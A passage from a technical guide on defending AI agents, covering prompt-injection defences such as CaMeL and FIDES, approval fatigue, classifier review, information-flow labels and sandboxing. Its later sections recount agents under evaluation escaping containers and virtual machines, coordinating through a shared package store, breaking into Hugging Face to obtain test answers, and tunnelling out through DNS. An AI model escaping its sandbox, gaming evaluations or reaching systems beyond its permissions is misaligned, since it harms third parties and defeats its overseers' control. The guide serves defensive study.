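| AC4A | Not measured; two case studies | Not measured |
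| AgentCap, with GPT-4o | AgentDojo: 45.6% to 5.1%; InjecAgent: 23.2% to 8.6% | Completed tasks fall by 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points |
| AgentCap, with GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo: 33.2% to 0%; InjecAgent: 12.0% to 0% | Completed tasks fall by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo: 39.1% to 0%; InjecAgent: 0% with it, for every attack type | API-Bank: correct calls fall from 73.0% to 68.3%, and tasks take 1 to 4 seconds longer |

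AgentCap's individual checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which a user would never notice.

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different models and people set up the policies in different ways. Suresh and Gao did run Progent and AgentCap on the same AgentDojo tasks. With no attacks, Progent completed 68.0% and AgentCap 78.4%, mostly because Progent's generated rules blocked argument values that its policy-writing model hadn't predicted. Progent's developers report a smaller loss in task completion. But the comparison favours AgentCap, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while a model generated Progent's.

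Progent's 1.0% comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. SEAgent's zeros depend on accurate labels, which a model drafted and people corrected. Ji and colleagues also measured task completion and attacks on different benchmarks, so it's unclear whether SEAgent also blocked ordinary AgentDojo tasks. On API-Bank tasks with two tools, correct calls fell from 74% to 50% in one version of the test, but much less in another.

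An attack can do harm even when a benchmark doesn't count it as successful. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the benchmark counted no successful attacks against the system, but injected instructions still caused payments to payees the user already knew. The accounts policy limits this kind of damage by requiring an open order, so a misled agent could pay Harlow Paper early but couldn't pay it money the company never owed. In one of the travel tasks, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The gateway let the email through because the written policy didn't forbid it.

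### What an approval should cover

The $2,400 payment is now waiting for the finance manager. Like the policy's own checks, her request should rely on the company's records and not on the agent's description. It could look like this:

```
PAY          Harlow Paper, supplier 88
ACCOUNT      ending 4471, unchanged since March 2024
AMOUNT       $2,400
ORDER        3112, price $2,400, nothing paid so far
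REQUESTED    by the accounts clerk, through the accounts agent
WHY ASK      the order is over $500
COVERS       payments on order 3112, up to $2,400 in total,
             until Friday at 17:00
```

The last entry shows her how far her consent goes. Her consent covers instalments, but if Harlow's bank details change between two of them, the gateway should require her approval again, because she approved a payment to the old account.

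The gateway can apply these limits only if it keeps track of them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals in a store that the agent can't modify, with an identifier for each approval and a count of how many times the agent has used it. Otherwise the agent could reuse an old approval or alter one.

AC4A shows why consent should expire. Its permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event might later delete another event on the same day. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that work only once, but note that somebody would still have to decide when each one expires.

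### When people approve without reading

An approval protects the company only if the finance manager reads the request. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later figure in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

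Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to describe a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

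Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have blocked only six more, so in this experiment human review would have added almost no protection beyond the classifier.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a finance manager spending her company's money. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

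People also avoid prompts when they can. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

This suggests asking for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual actions. They must have rejected some of those plans for their quality rather than their safety, but they seem to have read them. If the $500 threshold sends the finance manager 60 requests a day, raising it to $1,000 might make the company safer, provided she uses the time saved to read the remaining requests properly.

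### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a review by another model, the classifier. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading a file, and edits inside the current project also run without review. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something, and the results because injected instructions usually arrive in them. But without the results, if the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

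A quick check first blocks any action that might be dangerous, and a slower check then reviews the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as harmless. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, adding the slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

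In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The finance manager's approval avoids this problem because it specifies the order, the amount and the deadline, so software can compare them with the payment without interpreting anyone's words.

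When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops. This keeps an agent from trying one variation after another until the classifier makes a mistake.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed. OpenAI has since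 released a newer version of Auto-review.

The models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were running without the auto-review systems, cyber safeguards or system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

This is plausible, since breaking into another company's servers isn't subtle. But it is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, made after the event. It also doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, and they had already spent weeks finding ways round other restrictions. Detecting the activity wouldn't have been enough by itself. A monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. A reviewer that automatically blocks each unsafe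 action doesn't depend on somebody making the right decision after an alert.

### Where a fixed rule isn't enough

A fixed rule gives stronger assurance than a model's judgement. It always gives the same answer for the same call and records. A solver can also prove that a new version of the rule allows nothing the old one refused, which nobody can prove about a classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode's classifier for Anthropic, which then strengthened it. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in real use.

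But fixed rules work well only when a call has a clear structure. Software can look up a payment's order, supplier and amount, for example. A coding agent's main tool, however, may accept any command, so a rule that allows Python programs allows almost anything a Python program can do. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. A model is also useful when the decision depends on what someone meant, such as whether "clean up old branches" includes branches that colleagues use.

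The company can combine the two kinds of check by treating the fixed rules as an outer limit, as it could with policies derived from a task. The model could then refuse a payment that the rules allow, or send it to the finance manager, but it couldn't get money to Brightside Supplies.

Shah and Kathrotia describe another combination, in which a model extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. This could supply the delivery check that the accounts policy lacks. If the warehouse keeps only scanned delivery notes, a model could read the quantity delivered, and a fixed rule could refuse the payment if that quantity is lower than the quantity ordered. A forged note might still make the model report 40 boxes when only 30 arrived, but if the model reports 30 for an order of 40, the rule will refuse the payment whatever else the note says.

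## Tracking where data comes from and where it may go

Most of the checks in the previous section examine one call at a time, but two calls that are harmless separately can leak data together. Suppose the company now lets the accounts agent email suppliers about missing invoices. The agent can already read purchase orders, which contain prices. With both permissions, the agent could tell Harlow Paper what a rival, Penrose Print, charges for the same paper. As Zhou and Zhang point out, permission to read a document need not include permission to send it.

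Banning email once the agent has read an order would be too strict, because the agent couldn't then ask Harlow about Harlow's own order. The company instead needs a rule about which data may go to whom. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 real attacks on agent products and found that most violated secure information flow, meaning that data reached a place it shouldn't have.

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data. The label stays with the data as the agent uses it, and software checks the label before the data leaves the company or affects an important action.

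### Two kinds of label

A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use lists of permitted readers as confidentiality labels, which gives these rules:

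readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

x and y combined are trusted only if x is trusted and y is trusted

Suppose the clerk, the finance manager and Harlow may read Harlow's order, while the clerk, the finance manager and Penrose may read Penrose's. Only the clerk and the finance manager may read a table comparing the two. Before the agent sends an email, the gateway checks this condition:

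recipients ⊆ readers(message)

An email to Harlow about its own order passes, and one containing the comparison fails.

Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a least strict label that covers both, so software can combine any number of labels without a separate rule for each pair. Secrecy labels and integrity labels restrict flows in opposite directions. The Bell–LaPadula model, from the early 1970s, stops secrets from flowing down to people without clearance. For example, a program that has read Top Secret data can't write to a Secret file. Biba's 1977 report on integrity reversed this to stop doubtful data from flowing up into things that people rely on.

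An agent usually needs both checks. Costa and colleagues note that a confidentiality check alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, although it limits who can receive data because of an injection.

### A new bank account on an invoice

The company's payment tool accepts supplier numbers, so an invoice can't supply a bank account. Suppose instead that the tool required an account number, and that a forged invoice in Harlow's name announced a new one and asked the reader to use it. The values would have these labels:

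| Value | Source | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Order 3107, Harlow Paper | The clerk's request | Trusted |
| $480 | The company's purchase order | Trusted |
| Account ending 4471 | The supplier register | Trusted |
| Account ending 8831 | The invoice | Untrusted |

The policy allows a payment only if the account and the amount are both trusted. The invoice's account number therefore can't go into a payment unless it matches the register, and in this case it doesn't. The software has to compare the number with Harlow's own entry, because if a match with any supplier were enough, an invoice could send Harlow's money to Penrose.

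The label is easy to track while ordinary software moves the number around. But if a model reads the invoice and then types an account number, nobody can reliably tell which text the number came from. The cautious solution is to label everything the model writes after reading the invoice as untrusted. One invoice would then block every later payment, which is the problem SEAgent would have with this agent. CaMeL and FIDES reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

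### CaMeL

CaMeL comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and others. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the invoice like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program for the whole task.
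2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the tags over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

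The program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice(2291)
claimed = quarantined_model("find the account number", invoice)
entry   = read_register("Harlow Paper")
order   = read_order(3107)

if claimed == entry.account:
    pay(entry.account, order.price)
else:
    flag(invoice)
```

An instruction hidden in the invoice might cause the quarantined model to return a wrong value for "claimed", but it can't add a line to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the invoice. A wrong value can still change which branch runs, so a forger could get a genuine invoice flagged or a false one paid to Harlow's real account.

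The tags guard against a different mistake. Without them, if the planning model had written pay(claimed, order.price), the program would send money to the forger even though no one had altered the program. The policy function would refuse that call because "claimed" is tagged as untrusted.

CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension, looks for such mistakes before the program starts. It converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps and uses a proof tool to check whether any path breaks a rule, such as a ban on payments with untrusted recipients or amounts. If one does, the planning model receives that path and tries again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

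CaMeL's main drawback is that its planner has to anticipate everything. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on tasks in managing industrial equipment. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures on harmless tasks came from fixing the program before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In some cases, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued unchanged. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simpler defences, partly because it has to write longer programs.

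Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested several agents against attacks in a version of AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The reduction ranged from 35.6 percentage points with GPT-4.1 to zero with GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without CaMeL. They turned off CaMeL's data policies, so these results show the effect of planning without untrusted text but not the effect of the tags.

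### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model choose each action after seeing earlier results. It hides only the data that would make the conversation's label stricter:

1. A tool returns the invoice with a label on each field.
2. Software shows the model the trusted fields. It stores each untrusted field and shows the model only a variable name, such as #invoice_2291.account.
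3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. It can also ask a quarantined model to extract something from them, and the answer goes into a new variable.
4. If the model has to read a variable itself, it can open it, but the whole conversation then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, software puts the real values back and checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy.

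The policy can apply different rules to different arguments. For example, a message to the clerk may quote the invoice as long as the model chose the recipient without reading any untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
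|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

No attack broke the policy on either system when the checks were on, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. Hiding untrusted data saved many tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked, but FIDES still lost almost half of the banking tasks. Some of these losses were intentional, because those tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

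FIDES did worse on travel mainly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of those tasks. The security result depended on very good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

### A test in which every injection works

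*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a newer system called ELBA. Its model writes small programs in Haskell, a programming language that can reject forbidden kinds of action before a program runs. ELBA reads outside data through sub-agents. When a sub-agent reads an untrusted web page, its permissions drop to those of the page's source, an idea that goes back to Biba. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the sub-agent can still use any tools those permissions allow.

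ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL did when both enforced their policies. Their policies differed, which may explain part of the gap. Even with the policies switched off, all four models resisted all 105 attacks, so the ordinary benchmark could no longer show whether labels improved security.

Zhou and colleagues therefore made the attacks stronger. When a sub-agent read a malicious instruction, they replaced its task with that instruction, as if the injection had completely fooled it. These are the results without and with ELBA's policies:

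| Model | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% to 0% | 71% to 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% to 0% | 76% to 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% to 0% | 76% to 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% to 0% | 67% to 40% |

This is a better test of a label system, which is meant to limit the damage when the model fails. It is also fairly realistic, since OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, which had resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark. But the agents failed between about a third and nearly half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. That may be acceptable for an agent that pays suppliers, but probably not for one that only summarises news.

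### Deliberate exceptions

If the company applied these rules without exception, the agent could never pay an amount that appeared only on an invoice, even if the finance manager had checked it. Information-flow systems therefore allow two kinds of exception. Declassification releases restricted data to someone its label would exclude. Endorsement lets untrusted data influence a protected action.

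For example, a company's auditor may need to know the total the company paid its suppliers last year. Under the ordinary rule, the total has the same restrictions as all the payments it includes. The finance manager could write a declassification rule that lets the auditor see the total but not the individual payments. The decision to use this rule should depend only on trusted data, or an injected instruction could trigger the release.

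Endorsement should similarly specify the data and the check it has to pass. If Harlow really has changed banks, the finance manager can confirm this by phoning the number already on file, then update the register. That endorses the new account number but doesn't approve any particular payment. Zhou and Zhang note that Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, also distinguishes trusting data from approving an action.

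FIDES can also make an exception and let the planning model read very short answers from the quarantined model. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, which the planning model may read because one word is too short to contain a malicious instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues didn't test this restriction on answers in their benchmark, so the results don't show how safe it is.

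A short answer can still do a lot of harm. Zhou and Zhang consider a workflow that asks whether a draft is approved for external release. A false "yes" could send out confidential data, so the system also has to check that the source of the answer has the authority to approve the release. A series of short answers can also leak a longer secret. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to convey it. In FIDES's scheme, combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label alone wouldn't be enough to track how much information had got through. A careful policy would also limit the number of questions.

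### How the guarantee weakens

All these systems depend on accurate labels. If the company marks a shared folder as trusted but suppliers can upload files to it, a forged document will pass every integrity check. Costa and colleagues assume that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that somebody may have shared it more widely. Software can also propagate labels incorrectly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee ignores what the choice of action reveals. Similarly, CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

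Labels often get lost when an agent condenses its notes into long-term memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite research that tested 49 combinations of models and memory systems. In 48 of them, the memory kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust it. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The label also has to come from software the agent can't alter, because an attacker can write "source: supplier register" in an invoice.

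Attackers can also exploit the way agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent's planner never read the database, but the program it wrote pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the data. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and stopped all of these attacks. It reduced the share of work completed on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

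Labels can also become too strict. If an agent summarises 50 trusted messages and one untrusted one, a cautious rule that keeps every label makes the whole summary untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce this "label creep" by estimating which inputs influenced a result and dropping the labels of the others. Unlike the cautious rule, this method can miss a dangerous input. In *Sightline*'s AgentDojo test, no attack got past the integrity policy, but the method kept the labels of only "almost all" the data involved in attacks.

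When strict labels block too much work, people make more exceptions. A clerk who has to endorse 40 invoices a day may soon approve them as automatically as Claude Code's users approved commands. A company could instead trust any document that an injection detector has cleared, but the protection would be only as reliable as the detector. Costa and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can weaken the guarantee.

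Finally, someone has to label the results of every tool. If the company connects a new tool without labeling its results, it should treat them as both secret and untrusted, even though that will block some harmless work. Even correct labels work only inside the software that tracks them. Suppose the agent exports the supplier register to an ordinary spreadsheet, and a script later uploads the file to a website. Unless the file keeps its label and the upload is checked against the policy, nothing will stop the bank details from leaving the company.

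## Confining programs and network connections

A gateway can't check much once an agent runs its own code. Suppose the company lets the accounts agent write and run short Python scripts to compare a supplier's 300-line statement with the company's payment records. The gateway receives a call such as run("compare.py"). The script might match two columns of figures or copy the payment records to a website, and the call would look the same either way.

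Software could scan the script first, but a script can start other programs or fetch more code while it runs. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* in January 2026. The guidance explains that once an application has started another program, the application can't observe or control what that program does. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to run a restricted one. The company running the agent therefore also needs system controls, which cover every program the agent starts.

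### Three kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

Under operating-system restrictions, a program runs directly on the host machine, but the kernel blocks it from opening certain files or network connections. Seatbelt on Macs works this way. A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and divides the real hardware among them.

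| | Operating-system restrictions | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shares with the host | The kernel, and whatever files the rules leave open | The kernel, and any folders somebody connects to it | The hardware and the hypervisor |
| Cost | Almost no extra computing, but somebody must write rules that fit each program | Little extra computing, but somebody must build the container's files and keep them up to date | More memory and a slower start, because each one runs its own operating system |
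| What a flaw exposes | A gap in the rules exposes the user's files, and a kernel flaw exposes the whole machine | A kernel flaw exposes the host and every other container on it | A flaw in its own kernel exposes only that virtual machine, but a hypervisor flaw exposes the host |

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one. An incident at OpenAI supports the recommendation. On 19 July 2026, agents under test in a research environment used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine, according to OpenAI's technical report. The next day, OpenAI began requiring small virtual machines for all work in that environment.

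Virtual machines have flaws too. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that when OpenAI later set agents to attack its defences, some escaped from their virtual machines. Others communicated through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that separate virtual machines may share.

A container on a machine that holds nothing else of value is probably enough for the accounts agent's scripts. An agent that is good at finding new flaws needs a virtual machine, and its operator should still plan for it to escape.

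### Setting up the sandbox

The limits for the statement job might look like this:

```
SANDBOX      accounts agent, supplier statement job

READ         /job/input     copies of the statement and payment records
WRITE        /job/work
REFUSE       changes to configuration files, wherever they are
SECRETS      none
CONNECT TO   the package store
REFUSE       all other connections
AT THE END   copy out result.csv and delete the rest
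```

NVIDIA calls three of these controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary network addresses, blocking writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking changes to configuration files. It recommends the others. The company can set them up in this order:

1. **Limit reads and writes.** The company copies in the statement and the payment records, and leaves out the supplier register with its bank details. Limiting writes matters because computers run some files automatically, for example whenever somebody opens a command window. A script that could edit such a file could get its own code to run later, outside the sandbox.
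2. **Protect configuration files.** Many agents read their settings and standing instructions from files, and some of these files can start programs outside the sandbox. They need protection even inside the working folder. NVIDIA says the agent's software shouldn't even be able to ask for approval to change them, so a person has to make any edit directly.
3. **Keep secrets outside.** The script doesn't need the bank key, so the sandbox shouldn't contain it. If a job does need a key, an intermediary can hold it, as it does for payments.
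4. **Block outbound traffic by default.** This is the starting point for egress control, the rules on which outside addresses a system may contact. It makes it much harder for a script to send data out or for an intruder to control the sandbox remotely.
5. **Allow named destinations.** The script needs a library for reading spreadsheets, so the company allows one internal store of software packages. NVIDIA also recommends restricting lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A lookup can itself carry data out, so the sandbox should use only trusted resolvers, the servers that answer lookups.
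6. **Discard the environment afterwards.** Otherwise documents, code and secrets build up, and the next job can find them. The company keeps only the result, which it should label as untrusted.

NVIDIA recommends letting users approve exceptions, such as a connection to a new site, but requiring a new approval each time. This is safer than letting one approval cover all later connections, but it produces more prompts, and Claude Code users accepted nearly all the prompts they received. NVIDIA also suggests narrow allowlists, which reduce prompts, and a company-wide list of prohibitions that no user can override.

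### Reach through permitted services

The package store in this example downloads libraries from the internet and keeps copies. The sandbox has no internet connection, but the store does:

```
sandbox  ------------- X ------------->  internet     refused

sandbox  ----->  package store  ------>  internet     open
```

Each connection seems reasonable when considered separately. Together they give the sandbox a possible route to the internet, because it can reach whatever its permitted services can reach on its behalf. If D(x) is the set of systems that x may contact directly, the sandbox's reach in the worst case is:

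R(sandbox) = D(sandbox) ∪ R(x) for every x in D(sandbox)

The sandbox connects directly only to the package store, but the store connects to the internet, so the sandbox can reach the internet indirectly. The full list of what it can reach also has to include the connections of every further service, since the store may depend on a login server that has connections of its own.

This is the worst case, since a store that works correctly fetches only software packages. But if the store fetches any address it receives, or has a flaw that makes it do so, a program with no network access of its own can use it as a confused deputy to reach the network.

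The company could give the store its own allowlist of two public package sites. A stronger solution is to fill the store in advance and then disconnect it. D(package store) is then empty, and the sandbox can reach nothing beyond the store. The agent would have to wait for someone to add any new library, but this is a small inconvenience for a job that uses the same few libraries every month.

A shared service can also connect sandboxes to each other. If two of them can write to the store, one can leave a file for the other to read. The company can prevent this by making the store read-only for every sandbox.

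### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models escaped by a similar route in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

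In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the setting as highly isolated. The agents ran in separate containers without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, an internal package store. But many runs used the same login for the store, so they shared a service that agents could write to.

The problems had begun during training. In May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access around that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board.

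OpenAI's technical report gives the later events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the store crash. Responders discovered the takeover and shut the store down |
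| 6–7 July | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw, removed the shared login from new runs and resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store and started another message board |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly exposed, and posted them on the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
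| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |

The agents had worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to the evaluation. They used the exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its servers. They also gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's first account, they obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

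OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

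The ban on direct connections worked at least once. On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached it through the store, which still had the access that the sandbox lacked.

The repairs on 5 and 6 July didn't close this route. OpenAI blocked the known flaw, but the rebuilt store could still contact the internet, and agents found another flaw within two days. If OpenAI had filled the store in advance and disconnected it from the internet, a flaw in the store wouldn't have been enough for the agents to get out. They might still have found another way, given how much they managed elsewhere.

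The evaluation also gave the agents a reason to look. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer on a task were also more likely to join the board.

Training had probably made this worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the intended tools failed, and sometimes earned a reward for it. Removing the shared login made the first message board harder to recreate, but OpenAI was still asking persistent agents to solve problems that may have had no solution.

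### OpenAI's network changes

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off outbound network access from the affected research sandboxes and blocked their access to the store, which it later removed from that environment. It has since changed its network rules so that high-risk work may not have internet access, either directly or through another service. A job that needs web content can use only a service that supplies stored pages.

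Two separate sets of network controls now enforce these limits, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of connected computers. Other controls should prevent a program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still use. An agent that defeats one layer still has to defeat the other, unless both share a weakness, such as two firewalls with the same mistaken entry on their allowlists.

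OpenAI slowed its research while it made these changes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running code in research clusters or using tools there that could reach the internet. It later restored code execution with tighter restrictions.

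### The September DNS incident and the pause

On 20 September an agent in training found another indirect route. OpenAI had given it clues about the author of a blog post and asked it to find out more about that person. The agent was working with a stored copy of the web and wasn't meant to reach the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes what it did:

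1. Its search tool returned unrelated results, so it tried to contact other search engines. Those requests failed.
2. It guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored web and searched them for the answer.
3. It tried to contact a public chatbot directly, and the web proxy blocked the request.
4. It discovered that the training environment's own DNS resolver could contact the internet, and used DNS to exchange messages with a chatbot.

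The agent got a correct answer to a test question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked how to get broader web access.

The web proxy worked as intended, but the resolver, like the package store, was a permitted service with wider access than the sandbox. Restricting the sandbox to a trusted resolver, as NVIDIA recommends, wouldn't have been enough to stop the agent, because the resolver belonged to the training environment. A company also has to restrict which names the resolver will look up. OpenAI now limits lookups to a list of domains and DNS record types. It has also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent.

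Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring caught the access after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for responding to such alerts.

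OpenAI then found that other agents had also reached outside services through DNS. Monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. In others, the agent didn't get the information it wanted, so reviewers assumed that its attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services.

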